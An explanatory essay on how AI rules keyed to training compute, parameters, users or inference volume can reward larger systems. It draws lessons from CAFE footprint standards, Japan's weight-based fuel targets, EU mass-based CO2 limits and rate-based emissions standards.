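# Size measures in AI regulation: setting obligations by parameters, compute, users or inference without rewarding larger systems

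## What it means to adjust a rule for size

Size measures in AI regulation are quantities, such as the computation used to train a model or the number of people who use it, that lawmakers use to decide which developers owe safety and reporting duties and how heavy those duties are. AI systems differ enormously in the harm they could do, and no regulator could examine all of them closely. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by a working group at the governor's request, gives the usual justification for sorting them, which is that obligations should match the risk and fall on firms with the resources to comply.

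Adjusting for size can also weaken a rule. If a law measures harm relative to a product's size, a developer may be able to comply more easily by building or deploying something larger, without making anyone safer. Fuel-economy rules with looser targets for larger vehicles are a well-studied example. Whether an AI rule has the same effect depends on which measure of size lawmakers choose and, even more, on how the rule uses it.

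### Four measures of size

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that training adjusts. The parameter count is how many of these numbers the model has. Parameters are like the knobs on a mixing desk. More knobs allow finer control, but you can't tell from their number how well they have been set.

Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). It is like the total hours of labour that went into a bridge, as opposed to the number of workers on site on a given day. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100, a chip made for AI work, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at its rated speed. At that rate, one chip would need roughly a thousand years to reach 10^25 FLOP, the level above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose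 model poses systemic risk.

Reach and inference volume describe a model in use. Reach is the number of people or businesses that use a model or service directly over a period. Inference is the running of a trained model to produce outputs, and inference volume is the amount of inference over a period, counted in queries, operations or tokens (the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes). In a public library, reach would be the number of active card-holders and inference volume the number of loans. The two need not rise together, since a few members may borrow every day while thousands borrow once a year.

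Lawmakers have favoured training compute because more of it lets developers train larger models on more data, which has improved performance across many tasks, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Heim and Koessler argue that more compute tends to lower prediction error, lower error tends to increase capability, and greater capability tends to increase risk. They consider each of these links loose, so they call compute a very crude proxy for risk.

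### Threshold, scale and denominator

Any of these measures can be used to set a threshold, a value at which an obligation begins. The California report cites the EU's Digital Services Act, which puts online platforms under greater scrutiny once they have at least 45 million monthly active users in the EU. A platform with 400 million users is in the same tier as one with 46 million, while one with 44 million is outside it. The report acknowledges that most risks vary continuously, so any sharp threshold is unavoidably somewhat arbitrary for cases near it.

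A measure can instead serve as a scale, with duties that grow or shrink with size. A law that required one outside safety test for every ten million users would increase the duty with size, while fuel-economy targets that are looser for heavier cars reduce it. Economists call such size-adjusted standards attribute-based regulation. *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation* (Ito and Sallee, 2018) defines this as regulation under which compliance depends on a secondary attribute that is not the rule's intended target. For cars, the target is fuel use and the secondary attribute is weight. In the case Ito and Sallee studied, vehicles became heavier in response to the rule.

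The remaining option is to use size as a denominator, so that the rule divides harm by size and limits the result. This is a rate standard, such as a maximum number of incidents per million queries. An absolute limit, by contrast, caps total harm regardless of output. A rate standard is arithmetically equivalent to a scale. A cap of r incidents per million queries equals a cap of r × Q incidents in total, where Q is the number of queries in millions, so the total allowance rises in proportion to Q.

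A raw count of harms mixes the behaviour of a system with the scale of its deployment, which is a good reason to divide the count by a measure of use. US regulators, for example, require companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) explains that these counts should not be used to rank companies, because a company whose cars drive more miles has more opportunities to crash. The paper contrasts the counts with a study of 7.14 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human at the wheel, in which researchers could compare crashes per mile with a benchmark for human drivers. The denominator is generally called exposure, which *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) defines as the opportunity for harm to occur. Without an estimate of exposure, an analyst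 who sees harm rising cannot tell whether a system has become more dangerous or only more widely used.

All of that is an argument about measurement. A rate is the right figure for comparing how safe two systems are, and it does not follow that a rate is the right figure for limiting how much harm a developer may cause. A formula from Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, makes the gap visible. For deliberate misuse of AI, such as cyberattacks, they write expected yearly harm as

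E[H] = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts, P the probability that an attempt succeeds and h the harm from each success. A limit on harm per attempt constrains P × h and leaves N free. If N doubles and nothing else changes, harm doubles and the rate stays where it was. Law-and-economics scholars have an older pair of terms for this, which Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insurance for AI, carry over: an actor can reduce expected harm by taking more care in an activity or by doing less of it. A rate standard bears on care alone.

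### Duties to report and limits on harm

Most existing obligations on AI developers require them to disclose something, such as by publishing a safety plan, notifying a regulator of a serious incident or submitting to an audit. A developer can fulfil such a duty and still cause a good deal of harm, as long as it reports. If a developer were freed from a reporting duty as it grew, it would save money on paperwork and the regulator would know less about what it was doing. That loss matters, but the regulator could repair it later by asking for the information.

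A size adjustment would be a nuisance in a reporting rule, but in a limit on harm it could increase the number of injuries the law allows.

Incident reporting works fairly well as developers grow. The California report points out that a developer bears the cost of an incident report only when an incident occurs. Growth therefore adds reports only if it causes incidents, with one report for each.

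### Two developers, equal harm

Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, each cause 50 serious incidents a month. Alder's model answers 100 million queries a month and Birch's answers 1 billion. The regulator imposes a rate standard of 0.2 incidents per million queries.

| Case | Queries a month | Incidents | Incidents allowed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birch | 1 billion | 50 | 200 | Passes |
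| Alder | 100 million | 50 | 20 | Fails |
| Alder, after adding 150 million harmless queries | 250 million | 50 | 50 | Passes |
| Alder, after adding 300 million queries that cause 30 incidents | 400 million | 80 | 80 | Passes |

Alder fails and Birch passes, for equal harm. Birch could let its incidents rise to 200 a month and remain within the law.

Alder can comply by preventing 30 of its 50 incidents. It can also comply by preventing none of them and adding 150 million harmless queries, for example by using its model to finish people's sentences in an email program. The last row of the table shows a worse case, in which the new queries cause 0.1 incidents per million. Because that rate is below the cap, the new queries bring Alder's average down to the permitted level while total harm rises by 60 per cent. Any added use with an incident rate below the cap helps a developer to comply,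 however much harm the developer was already causing.

One argument for the rate standard is that Birch is ten times safer per query than Alder. If Birch closed and all its users moved to Alder, their billion queries a month would produce 500 incidents instead of 50, assuming Alder's rate held. A regulator who punished both companies equally for their 50 incidents each might therefore drive people towards the more dangerous product. A rule that favours growth is useful when a safer developer takes users from a less safe one, because this reduces harm, but it has no such benefit when the extra queries are new, as with Alder's email feature.

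Something like the divergence between rates and totals has already occurred. Trout and colleagues built one index of incidents involving the most advanced AI and another of its use, both set to 1 in 2023. By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.77 and the usage index 19.26, so incidents had nearly quadrupled while incidents per unit of use had fallen by about 80 per cent. Under a rate cap fixed at the 2023 level, the industry could have had about five times as many incidents in 2025 as it did and still complied, but it would have far exceeded an absolute limit fixed at the 2023 level.

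The indices are rough. The incident index combines press reports, lawsuits and companies' own disclosures, including counts of banned accounts, which may rise because a company polices its service better. The lead author also works for a company that underwrites AI insurance. The ratio still falls when any single series is removed, to between 11 and 31 per cent of its starting value in 2025.

### The size incentive

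Any rule rewards growth if the developer's burden falls when its system gets larger but no safer. The size incentive is that change in burden, where burden means both the duties a developer owes and the improvements it must still make to comply. By this test, the rate standard in the example rewards growth, because Alder began with 30 incidents to eliminate and had none to eliminate after adding harmless queries.

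Under an absolute limit of 40 incidents a month, by contrast, Alder and Birch would each have to prevent ten incidents, and 150 million harmless queries would not change that requirement.

A rule can also fail in the opposite direction, by penalizing growth that adds no risk. If the regulator charged a safety fee on every query, Alder would pay more because of its email feature, even though the feature hurt nobody. Compute thresholds can have the same fault because, as Heim and Koessler acknowledge, some models that took a great deal of compute to train may be of minimal concern. Developers respond by holding back useful products or keeping them just under the threshold. This fault deserves weight, but where the harm is grave, wasting money on a harmless product is less serious than leaving people injured by a product that was excused because it is large.

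An ordinary threshold does not reward growth under this test, because a developer that crosses it takes on duties and keeps them as it grows. A threshold that moves with the largest existing model, which Heim and Koessler mention as a possibility, can reward growth. Suppose the threshold is set at a tenth of that model's training compute. If the largest model took 10^27 FLOP, the threshold is 10^26, and an older model of 3 × 10^26 from the same developer is covered. If the developer then trains a model of 10^28 FLOP, the threshold rises to 10^27 and the older model is no longer covered, even though it hasn't changed.

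### What present laws do

Most AI laws in force that refer to size use it as a threshold rather than dividing harm by it. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) surveyed the compute thresholds of the EU, the United States and Britain, including a US executive order since revoked, and found that all of them attached obligations to training compute and none to inference. California, New York and Illinois all set their thresholds at 10^26 FLOP, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. Illinois also sets a revenue threshold, so larger developers there have more obligations by both measures. The heaviest obligations fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*.

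When these laws quantify harm, they use absolute thresholds, which are the same for a developer with a billion users as for one with a million. Anterola and colleagues cite the California and New York acts, which define catastrophic risk as a material contribution to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars in damage.

The direct reward for size is therefore mainly a danger of designs that legislators might adopt. The danger is still real, because a limit on incidents per million queries sounds fair and has a respectable basis in the argument from exposure.

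Developers already benefit indirectly from growth. An annual audit or a published safety plan probably costs a developer much the same whether it serves ten million people or a billion, so the cost per user falls as the company grows. A developer that reports its incidents as a rate will look safer to officials, insurers and customers after any expansion into harmless uses. And because compute thresholds exclude inference, a developer can grow by using more inference compute without moving closer to a threshold. Ansari gives the example of a capability that would take 10^26 FLOP of training if the model answered in a single pass, but perhaps only 10^24 if it made repeated attempts and reasoned for longer each time someone used it. The smaller training run would fall below every numerical threshold in Ansari's survey.

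## What footprint and weight rules did to cars

Congress created the US Corporate Average Fuel Economy (CAFE) standards in 1975, after an oil crisis, when American cars averaged about 13 miles per gallon (mpg). The law requires the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to set them at the "maximum feasible" level, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California leads lawsuit challenging Trump's rollback of fuel economy rules* (2026). Before 2011, the standard for cars was 27.5 mpg, whatever their size. Since model year 2011, it has depended on footprint, according to NHTSA's *Corporate Average Fuel Economy Standards for Model Years 2024-2026* (2022).

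### From a car's dimensions to a company's target

A vehicle's footprint is its wheelbase (the distance between the front and rear axles) multiplied by its track width (the distance between the left and right wheels), or roughly the area of the rectangle between its four tyres. A car with a wheelbase of 103.5 inches and a track width of 64 inches has a footprint of 46 square feet.

The formula that turns this number into a target is a "constrained linear function", in the words of NHTSA's *The Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule III* (2025), the proposal that preceded the current rule. The straight line runs through fuel used per mile, not miles per gallon, and regulators cut it off at both ends:

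T(F) = 1 / min[ max(cF + d, 1/a), 1/b ]

Here F is the footprint, T the target in mpg, and c and d the slope and starting point of the line. The constants a and b are the highest and lowest possible targets. The curve is flat for the smallest cars, slopes down through the middle and is flat again for the largest. A small increase in size does not lower the target for a car on either flat end.

Suppose the line allows 0.8 gallons per 100 miles plus 0.05 gallons for each square foot of footprint, with a minimum of 2.8 and a maximum of 3.6. These round numbers are close to the 2012 curve for cars. The allowance then rises with footprint only between 40 and 56 square feet. The car described above misses its target, so its maker adds nine inches to the wheelbase.

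| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Footprint | 46 sq ft | 50 sq ft |
| Fuel allowed per 100 miles | 3.1 gallons (32.3 mpg) | 3.3 gallons (30.3 mpg) |
| Fuel used per 100 miles | 3.2 gallons (31.3 mpg) | 3.25 gallons (30.8 mpg) |
| Result | Misses by 0.1 | Beats the target by 0.05 |

The longer car is heavier and burns about 75 gallons more over 150,000 miles, yet it now counts in its maker's favour.

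No single car has to meet its own target. A maker has to meet an average across everything it sells in a class, and both sides of the comparison are sales-weighted harmonic averages:

required = ΣNᵢ / Σ(Nᵢ/Tᵢ)  achieved = ΣNᵢ / Σ(Nᵢ/Mᵢ)

Nᵢ is the number of cars sold of model i, Tᵢ is its target and Mᵢ is its measured fuel economy. A harmonic average is the right one because it reflects total fuel use. If a maker sells one car that gets 20 mpg and one that gets 40, driving each 100 miles takes 7.5 gallons in total. That works out to 26.7 mpg, not the 30 mpg a simple average would give.

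The legal CAFE standard is therefore a set of curves, as NHTSA points out, and the mpg figure in the headlines is a projection that depends on which vehicles the industry sells. A maker can lower its own requirement by making its models larger or by selling more of the large ones it already has.

### How a slope becomes a subsidy

Ito and Sallee put this into a general model. They write e for the characteristic that the regulator cares about (fuel economy) and a for the attribute that sets the target (size or weight). The rule is

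e ≥ σ(a) + κ

where κ is a constant that sets the overall strictness and σ(a) is the part that varies with the attribute. Its slope, σ′(a), is negative in every real fuel-economy rule they discuss, since larger or heavier cars get lower targets.

A buyer of type n gets value Fₙ(a, e) from a car that costs C(a, e) to build. Competition keeps the price at cost. The market then settles on the a and e that maximize

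Fₙ(a, e) − C(a, e) + λₙ[e − σ(a) − κ]

The symbol λ is the shadow price of the rule, which means what it would be worth to be excused one unit of the standard. It is zero for a car that would have complied anyway. Setting the derivatives to zero gives two conditions:

∂F/∂e − ∂C/∂e = −λ

∂F/∂a − ∂C/∂a = λσ′(a)

By the first condition, cars become more fuel-efficient than buyers would pay for without the rule, and the gap is λ. The rule is meant to do this, because other people benefit when a driver burns less fuel. In the second condition, σ′(a) is negative, which makes the right-hand side negative, so cars also become larger than buyers would pay for without the rule. This side effect amounts to a subsidy to size of −λσ′(a) per unit, which is the pressure to comply times the steepness of the curve.

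Ito and Sallee estimated a shadow price of $258 per mpg per car in Japan, which they consider rough. In the example above, the target falls by about half an mpg for each added square foot, so at that shadow price each square foot would be worth about $125 to the maker.

The waste from such a subsidy is about half the square of the subsidy, multiplied by how much size changes per dollar of subsidy. Doubling the subsidy therefore quadruples the waste, and there is no waste if size can't change. Tightening the rule raises λ, so a stricter standard with the same slope rewards added size more.

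### Evening out the cost of compliance

A serious argument for the slope is that it can make the same total improvement less expensive. Ito and Sallee illustrate this with two 2012 models, a Honda Accord with a 3.5-litre engine and a smaller Volkswagen Jetta. A flat standard would require a much larger improvement from the Accord, and improvements get more expensive as engineers use up the easy ones. If the last mpg costs $400 on the Accord and $100 on the Jetta, shifting one mpg of improvement from the Accord to the Jetta would save $300. A target that depends on size requires about the same improvement from both cars, which narrows the gap in the cost of the last mpg.

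Credit trading can close that gap without changing the size of any car. A maker that beats its standard earns credits and can sell them to one that falls short. The Accord's maker would pay the Jetta's maker between $100 and $400 to do the extra work. If the market for credits is competitive, every maker faces the same λ. Ito and Sallee prove that the best policy is then a flat standard, σ′(a) = 0, strict enough that λ equals the benefit to society of one more unit of fuel economy. Under those conditions, a slope only adds the distortion. They report that CAFE had such trading from 2012, so the cost argument for its slope was weak even when the slope was new.

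Where firms can't trade, some slope is worthwhile, but not enough to equalize costs completely, because a steeper slope increases distortion as it evens out costs. Regulators in the United States and Japan instead fitted a line through the size and fuel economy of cars already on sale. Ito and Sallee show that this would be right only if makers never changed a car's size in response. NHTSA refitted its lines in the 2025 proposal because the relationship between footprint and fuel economy had shifted since model year 2008. By then the footprint rule had been influencing designs for more than a decade, so the new lines may have built some of the old distortion into the new standard.

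The proof's assumptions don't quite hold, because car makers have market power and the harm a car does depends on how far people drive it as well as on its fuel economy. Heavier vehicles tend to last longer and so burn more fuel over their lives, which is a reason to treat them more strictly.

### Bunching at Japan's weight steps

Japan provides an unusually clean test of whether makers change a car's size to suit a rule, because its fuel-economy targets fall in steps as weight rises. Under the standards in force until 2008, the target was 13 km per litre for a car just below 1,520 kg and 10.5 for a car of 1,520 kg. Adding a few kilograms could therefore lower a car's target substantially, but only if it moved the car past a step.

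Economists call the resulting cluster of models bunching. Without such a rule, the number of models should vary smoothly with weight, so an excess just on the favourable side of a step is evidence that makers adjusted their cars' weights to land there. Researchers first used this method to study income tax, where people's incomes cluster at the edges of tax brackets.

Ito and Sallee, in the 2014 working version of their paper, applied this method to every new model sold in Japan from 2001 to 2013, between 1,100 and 1,700 a year. They sorted the models into 10 kg bins and fitted a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out the bins at the steps. The curve estimates how many models there would have been at each weight without the steps. They then adjusted the curve to account for where the extra models at each step came from, assuming that they came from the weight band immediately below. Some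 makers may have added more weight than this assumes, so the estimates of added weight may be too low.

There were 3.75 times as many car models at 1,520 kg as the smooth curve predicted, and 8.5 times as many at 2,020 kg. Overall, the rule made about 10 per cent of models heavier, by an average of 110 kg, or roughly a tenth of a car's weight.

When Japan introduced a new schedule in 2009, with narrower steps at different weights, the clusters moved to the new steps. This is the best evidence that the rule caused the clusters, because they would have stayed where they were if engineers had favoured certain weights for other reasons.

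The added weight undermined the rule, since heavier cars burn more fuel, and it endangered other people. Ito and Sallee used an estimate that an extra 1,000 pounds raises a vehicle's chance of being involved in a death by 0.09 percentage points, compared with an average of 0.19 per cent. At $9.3 million per life, an extra 110 kg costs about $2,000 per affected car. With 5 million new cars a year and a tenth of them affected, the total is about $1 billion a year and roughly 100 additional deaths over the lifetime of each year's cars. They present this as a back-of-the-envelope figure. It is especially sensitive to the assumption that the heavier models sold about as well as the rest, because their data count models, not sales.

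### What makers did when they redesigned a model

Bunching shows which weights makers chose, but not what they gave up to reach them. In 2009 Japan also began paying buyers $1,000 for any model that met the new weight-based target early ($700 for kei-cars, a class of very small cars). Ito and Sallee matched 675 models sold in 2008 with their 2012 versions. Most of the ordinary cars that newly qualified had become more fuel-efficient and heavier. Their makers had met the target partly by improving fuel economy and partly by adding weight, which lowered the target.

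The schedule is almost flat at the weights of kei-cars, so adding weight would have gained their makers little. Most kei-cars that qualified improved their fuel economy and became slightly lighter. Kei-car buyers may care more about fuel, which could account for some of the difference from other cars, but the pattern matches the theory's prediction that makers add weight where the slope is steep and not where it is flat.

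Ito and Sallee used these choices to infer the cost of each kind of change. Changing a car's weight by 100 kg cost makers and buyers roughly $1,600, and changing its fuel use by one litre per 100 km cost them roughly $1,500. They used those figures to simulate Japan's schedule as a minimum for every model. In the simulation, fuel use fell by 0.76 litres per 100 km, or about 10 per cent, at an average cost of $1,843 a car. Cars gained 33 kg on average, which accounted for about 30 per cent of the cost. The weight-based rule was still more efficient than a flat standard without trading, because it spread the costs more evenly. A flat standard with trading was more efficient than either.

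The American curve slopes smoothly, so makers have no step to cluster at and the bunching method can detect little. A smooth slope still gives makers a small reward for growth at every size. Whitefoot and Skerlos (2012) studied it by simulation instead, combining engineering estimates of design costs with a model of which cars people buy. Ito and Sallee report their conclusion that enlarging footprints would be a major way for makers to adjust to tighter CAFE standards. Average vehicle size rose by between 2 and 32 per cent in most of the scenarios. The range is wide because nobody knows precisely how much buyers value size against acceleration, and the incentive could disappear if they care little about size and a lot about acceleration. The simulation is a forecast and weaker evidence than the Japanese data, but it concerns the rule the United States adopted.

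### The boundary between cars and light trucks

CAFE has a second size adjustment, older than the footprint one. It puts passenger cars and light trucks in separate fleets and gives trucks easier targets. A vehicle that moves from the car class to the truck class gets a lower target even if its footprint stays the same.

The truck class was meant for vehicles that carry cargo or drive off-road. By 2025, according to NHTSA, 68 per cent of new light vehicles qualified for it, though most of those were little use for carrying cargo and could not realistically drive off-road. Many were crossovers (tall cars built on passenger-car platforms) with all-wheel drive or a third row of seats. NHTSA contends that makers added features to such vehicles solely to meet the definition, which raised their cost and fuel use. It also blames the separate rules for cars and trucks for the near-disappearance of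 the station wagon. A wagon counted as a car, and its extra weight lowered the average fuel economy of a maker's cars, while a minivan or crossover could do the same job and count as a truck.

NHTSA made these points while arguing for a weaker standard, so it had reason to emphasize the old rule's failures. Families might also have switched to taller vehicles without encouragement from regulators. Still, the account fits what Ito and Sallee found in Japan, where makers crossed a regulatory threshold as soon as doing so was profitable.

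### Europe's targets by mass

The European Union adjusts its carbon dioxide limits by mass. Under Regulation (EU) 2019/631, each maker's limit is

limit = fleet-wide target + slope × (maker's average mass − reference mass)

For 2020 the slope was 0.0333 grams per kilometre for each kilogram, so a maker whose cars were 100 kg heavier than the reference mass could emit 3.3 grams more per kilometre. The reference mass follows the average mass of new cars after a delay, so a maker could gain by adding weight to its cars faster than its rivals did. If all makers added weight together, the reference would eventually catch up and cancel the gain.

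In 2025 the slope turned slightly negative, so makers of heavier cars now have slightly tighter limits. The change was a by-product of how the regulation sets the slope, which is by fitting a line through the emissions and mass of the cars that Europeans registered in 2021. By then, many of the heaviest cars were electric or plug-in hybrids with official emissions of zero or close to it, so the line sloped downward. Earlier, when heavy cars had big engines, the same method gave their makers looser limits.

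### Why lawmakers chose footprint

NHTSA says it bases fuel economy targets on footprint for crash safety. In CAFE's early years, makers met the flat standard partly by selling smaller, lighter cars, whose occupants were more likely to be hurt in a collision. A footprint rule removes that incentive because a smaller car gets a harder target. It also lets makers use lighter materials without facing a harder target, as they would under a weight-based rule.

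The argument is a sound objection to shrinking cars, but it doesn't support rewarding makers for enlarging them. Ito and Sallee point out that a larger car protects its own occupants, who can choose to pay for that protection, but endangers pedestrians and people in other cars, who have no say. They cite the economist Mark Jacobsen, who found footprint standards roughly neutral for safety overall.

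Fairness to the makers of large vehicles was probably as important. Ford's average car was bigger than Toyota's in 2011, so a flat standard would have required more of Ford. Some observers think that the US chose footprint to protect its carmakers from Asian rivals, and that the EU chose mass to protect German makers from French and Italian ones. Footprint does spread the burden more evenly, but a regulator could do that without rewarding growth. For example, it could base each maker's relief on the average size of its cars in some past year. A maker can't change what it sold in the past, so it would get no extra relief for building larger cars now.

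Footprint is also harder to change than weight. Ito and Sallee's data suggest that Japanese makers could control weight to within 10 kg, whereas lengthening the wheelbase usually means redesigning a platform that several models share. This is a good reason to prefer footprint, because the waste depends on how easily makers can change the attribute. The reason is weaker over a decade, since makers replace most of their platforms in that time anyway. NHTSA's forecasts of car footprints have been far enough off that it applies a correction when it sets the minimum standard for domestically built cars.

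### The rule of September 2026

On 30 September 2026 NHTSA published a rule that rewrote CAFE for model years 2022 to 2031. It took effect on 30 November. The new standards correspond to these averages in 2031, according to National Law Review (2026):

| Model year 2031 | Standards of 2024 | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger cars | 65.8 mpg | 40.2 mpg |
| Light trucks | 45.4 mpg | 26.4 mpg |
| All vehicles | 49.3 mpg | 34.9 mpg |

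CBS News' *Trump administration rolls back Biden-era fuel economy standards* (2026) gives a different figure for the 2024 standards, "an earlier projection of 50.4 mpg", which most of the press also uses. The most likely explanation is that both numbers come from the same curves, with different forecasts of what people will buy. With cars at 65.8 mpg and trucks at 45.4, the harmonic average is 50.4 if trucks are 68 per cent of sales and 49.3 if they are about 75 per cent. The fleet requirement can thus drop by more than 1 mpg without any change in the law if buyers or makers move towards trucks.

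The rule keeps footprint but changes the boundary between passenger cars and trucks. From model year 2030, a third row of seats will no longer make a vehicle a truck. A vehicle that qualifies as a truck by its off-road ability will have to meet all four of NHTSA's measures of ground clearance and body angles. NHTSA expects many crossovers, sport utility vehicles and minivans to be reclassified as passenger cars. Trucks would make up only about 29 per cent of the 2031 fleet, calculated from the averages in the table.

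Reclassifying crossovers from trucks to cars explains most of the fall in the standards in 2030, when the truck standard drops by 14.4 per cent and the car standard drops slightly. Suppose that cars average 40 mpg, crossovers 32 and pickups 24, and that each sells equally well. When crossovers count as trucks, the truck average is 27.4 mpg and the car average is 40. When they count as cars, the truck average falls to 24 and the car average to 35.6, although no vehicle has changed. NHTSA did the actual loosening by resetting the level of the curves to match what petrol and diesel vehicles could achieve without help from electric ones.

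NHTSA describes the aim of its final rule, *The Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule III* (2026), as removing "regulatory distortions" that led makers to design vehicles out of line with what families wanted. Its diagnosis of the boundary is close to the economists', but it departs from them on credit trading. Makers will not be able to trade credits earned from model year 2028 onwards. In its proposal, NHTSA had argued that trading gave a windfall to companies that make only electric cars, and that other makers should spend the money on improving their own fleets. But in Ito and Sallee's model, trading made a slope unnecessary. The new rule keeps the slope and ends the trading, so differences in cost between makers will be harder to even out.

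This may matter little for now, because Congress cut the fine for missing a CAFE standard to zero in 2025. If a maker loses nothing by falling short, being excused one mpg is worth almost nothing to it, so the shadow price λ is close to zero. The subsidy to size and the incentive to save fuel are then close to zero too. Some pressure may remain, since makers plan models years ahead and a later Congress could restore the fines.

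California leads a group of 26 states, counties and cities that sued over the rule on 2 October. The Natural Resources Defense Council and a coalition including the Sierra Club and Public Citizen filed separate suits the same week, the Los Angeles Times reported. All the plaintiffs argue that the standards fall short of the "maximum feasible" level. California also objects that NHTSA left existing electric vehicles out of its starting point, and says the rule requires less than the US fleet achieved in 2021. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, whose members include General Motors, Toyota and Volkswagen, has backed the government, according to Jalopnik's *Surprise, Surprise* (2026). The Transportation Department estimates that the rule saves makers $1,289 a vehicle and costs drivers more than $1,600 in extra fuel.

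### What carries over to AI

The formula for the subsidy applies to any limit that loosens with size. In the earlier example of a cap on incidents per million queries, Alder's harmless email feature had the same effect as nine inches of wheelbase, raising the allowance faster than the harm. The formula also implies that if a regulator responds to such padding by tightening the cap without changing its slope, padding will become more valuable. Any AI law that gives one category of system easier treatment risks repeating the history of the truck class, because developers will have reason to build whatever feature the category requires.

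Credit trading is harder to apply to AI. It works for petrol because a gallon saved by one maker is as good as a gallon saved by another. A developer whose model helps someone build a weapon can't make up for it by buying credits from a more careful rival. An AI regulator would need another way to spare some developers a disproportionate cost.

The largest difference between cars and AI models is that a car's size is easier for outsiders to check and matters more to buyers. Anyone can measure a wheelbase with a tape measure. Buyers can see how big a car is, and they have to pay for the extra steel and park the car, so a maker that stretches a car too far will lose sales. Japan's car makers had to physically add the 110 kg and sell the heavier cars. Outsiders know a model's parameter count and training compute mostly from what the developer reports. Users pay for what the model can do, and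 they would not notice if it had twice as many parameters and the same abilities. A developer that pads a model may therefore lose few customers, and where the regulator relies on the developer's own figures, the developer could get the same effect by changing how it counts as by changing the model.

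## Limits on rates and limits on totals in emissions policy

Rate standards for pollution loosen the limit on a company as its output grows, just as footprint rules loosen the limit on a car as its dimensions grow. If E is a company's emissions in tonnes and Q is its output, a rate standard requires E ≤ rQ, so each extra unit of output allows the company r more tonnes. An absolute limit requires E ≤ L, where L is fixed.

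### A tax and a subsidy in one rule

That allowance is worth money to any company that is struggling to comply. Holland, Hughes and Knittel (2009) worked out the consequences for a company with several products. Let qᵢ be the quantity of product i, pᵢ its price, Cᵢ(qᵢ) the cost of making it and βᵢ its emissions per unit. Under a rate standard the company maximizes

Σ[pᵢqᵢ − Cᵢ(qᵢ)] + λ[rΣqᵢ − Σβᵢqᵢ]

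As in the fuel-economy model, λ is the shadow price, here the amount the company would pay for permission to emit one more tonne. Setting the derivative for each product to zero gives

pᵢ = Cᵢ′(qᵢ) + λβᵢ − λr

The term λβᵢ works like a tax on emissions, and −λr works like a subsidy on every unit produced, clean or dirty. This implicit subsidy is the value to the company of the extra emissions it is allowed when it produces more. An absolute limit replaces rΣqᵢ with L, which does not change with output, so the subsidy disappears and the tax remains. A sloping fuel-economy target subsidizes size in the same way that a rate limit subsidizes output, with r corresponding to the target's slope.

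A hypothetical electricity company has coal plants that emit 1 tonne of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour (MWh) and gas plants that emit 0.4 tonnes. The rate standard is 0.7 tonnes per MWh, and the shadow price is $20 a tonne.

| Effect on the cost of 1 MWh | Coal | Gas |
|---|---|---|
| Rate standard | +$6 | −$6 |
| Absolute limit with the same shadow price | +$20 | +$8 |

Both rules make coal $12 more expensive relative to gas, so both give the company the same reason to switch to gas. But the rate standard makes gas power cheaper to produce than it would be with no climate policy, even though gas also pollutes.

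Total emissions can therefore rise. The company starts with 60 million MWh from coal and 40 million MWh from gas, and it can comply in several ways.

| Response | Coal (million MWh) | Gas (million MWh) | Emissions (million tonnes) | Tonnes per MWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rule | 60 | 40 | 76 | 0.76 |
| Cuts coal only | 40 | 40 | 56 | 0.70 |
| Adds gas only | 60 | 60 | 84 | 0.70 |
| Cuts some coal and adds more gas | 55 | 55 | 77 | 0.70 |

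If every company chose the last response, all would comply with the law and the industry would emit more than before. An absolute limit of 70 million tonnes per company would have ruled out both responses that raise emissions.

### Low-carbon fuel standards

Holland, Hughes and Knittel studied California's proposed low-carbon fuel standard, which Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger ordered in January 2007. The standard limits the average emissions per unit of energy in the fuel that companies sell. California aimed to cut that average by 10 per cent.

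Their model has a high-carbon fuel, such as petrol, and a low-carbon one, such as maize ethanol. Emissions rise if the added ethanol emits more than the lost petrol would have. This can happen when ethanol supply and demand respond strongly to price while those for petrol do not, because the subsidy then adds a lot of ethanol and the tax removes little petrol. It can also happen when the standard is weak, meaning r is high. The tax on the dirtier fuel is λ(β_H − r) and the subsidy to the cleaner one is λ(r − β_L), where β_H and β_L are the two emission rates, so a higher r shrinks the tax and enlarges the subsidy. In either case, emissions rise only if total energy use rises. Holland and colleagues also prove that the best standard of this kind is sometimes too weak to have any effect.

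They then simulated a national standard using the US fuel market of 2005, with a wide range of assumptions about how supply and demand respond to price. Emissions fell in every case across their two main scenarios, so they consider an increase unlikely in practice. Emissions came closest to rising under a standard that cut carbon per unit of energy by 1 per cent. In the scenario where supply and demand responded most to price, Americans used slightly more fuel at a slightly lower price, but emissions still fell by about 1 per cent. A 10 per cent standard reduced emissions by 20 to 25 per cent, because the ethanol it required was expensive enough to make people buy less fuel.

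The trouble was the cost. Under the 10 per cent standard, each tonne of avoided emissions cost producers and consumers between $307 and $2,272. The same reduction under an absolute limit with tradable permits cost between $60 and $868 a tonne. The more price-responsive scenario makes the reason clear:

| | No policy | 10 per cent rate standard | Absolute limit, same emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total fuel (billion gallons) | 117 | 104 | 94 |
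| Ethanol (billion gallons) | 2.6 | 43 | 3.2 |
| Price per gallon | $2.27 | $2.87 | $3.52 |

Under the absolute limit, most of the reduction comes from people using less fuel. Less driving doesn't help a company meet a rate standard, so the company has to replace a very large amount of petrol with ethanol. Pump prices are lower under a rate standard, which helps explain why politicians like this kind of rule.

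These figures are not forecasts, because both scenarios raise ethanol from 2 per cent of the fuel supply to around 40 per cent, far beyond anything in the data, and at the expensive end petrol costs about $15 a gallon. The ranking of the two policies is more reliable than the estimated gap between them, because a tradable limit lets companies and drivers use whichever reductions are cheapest.

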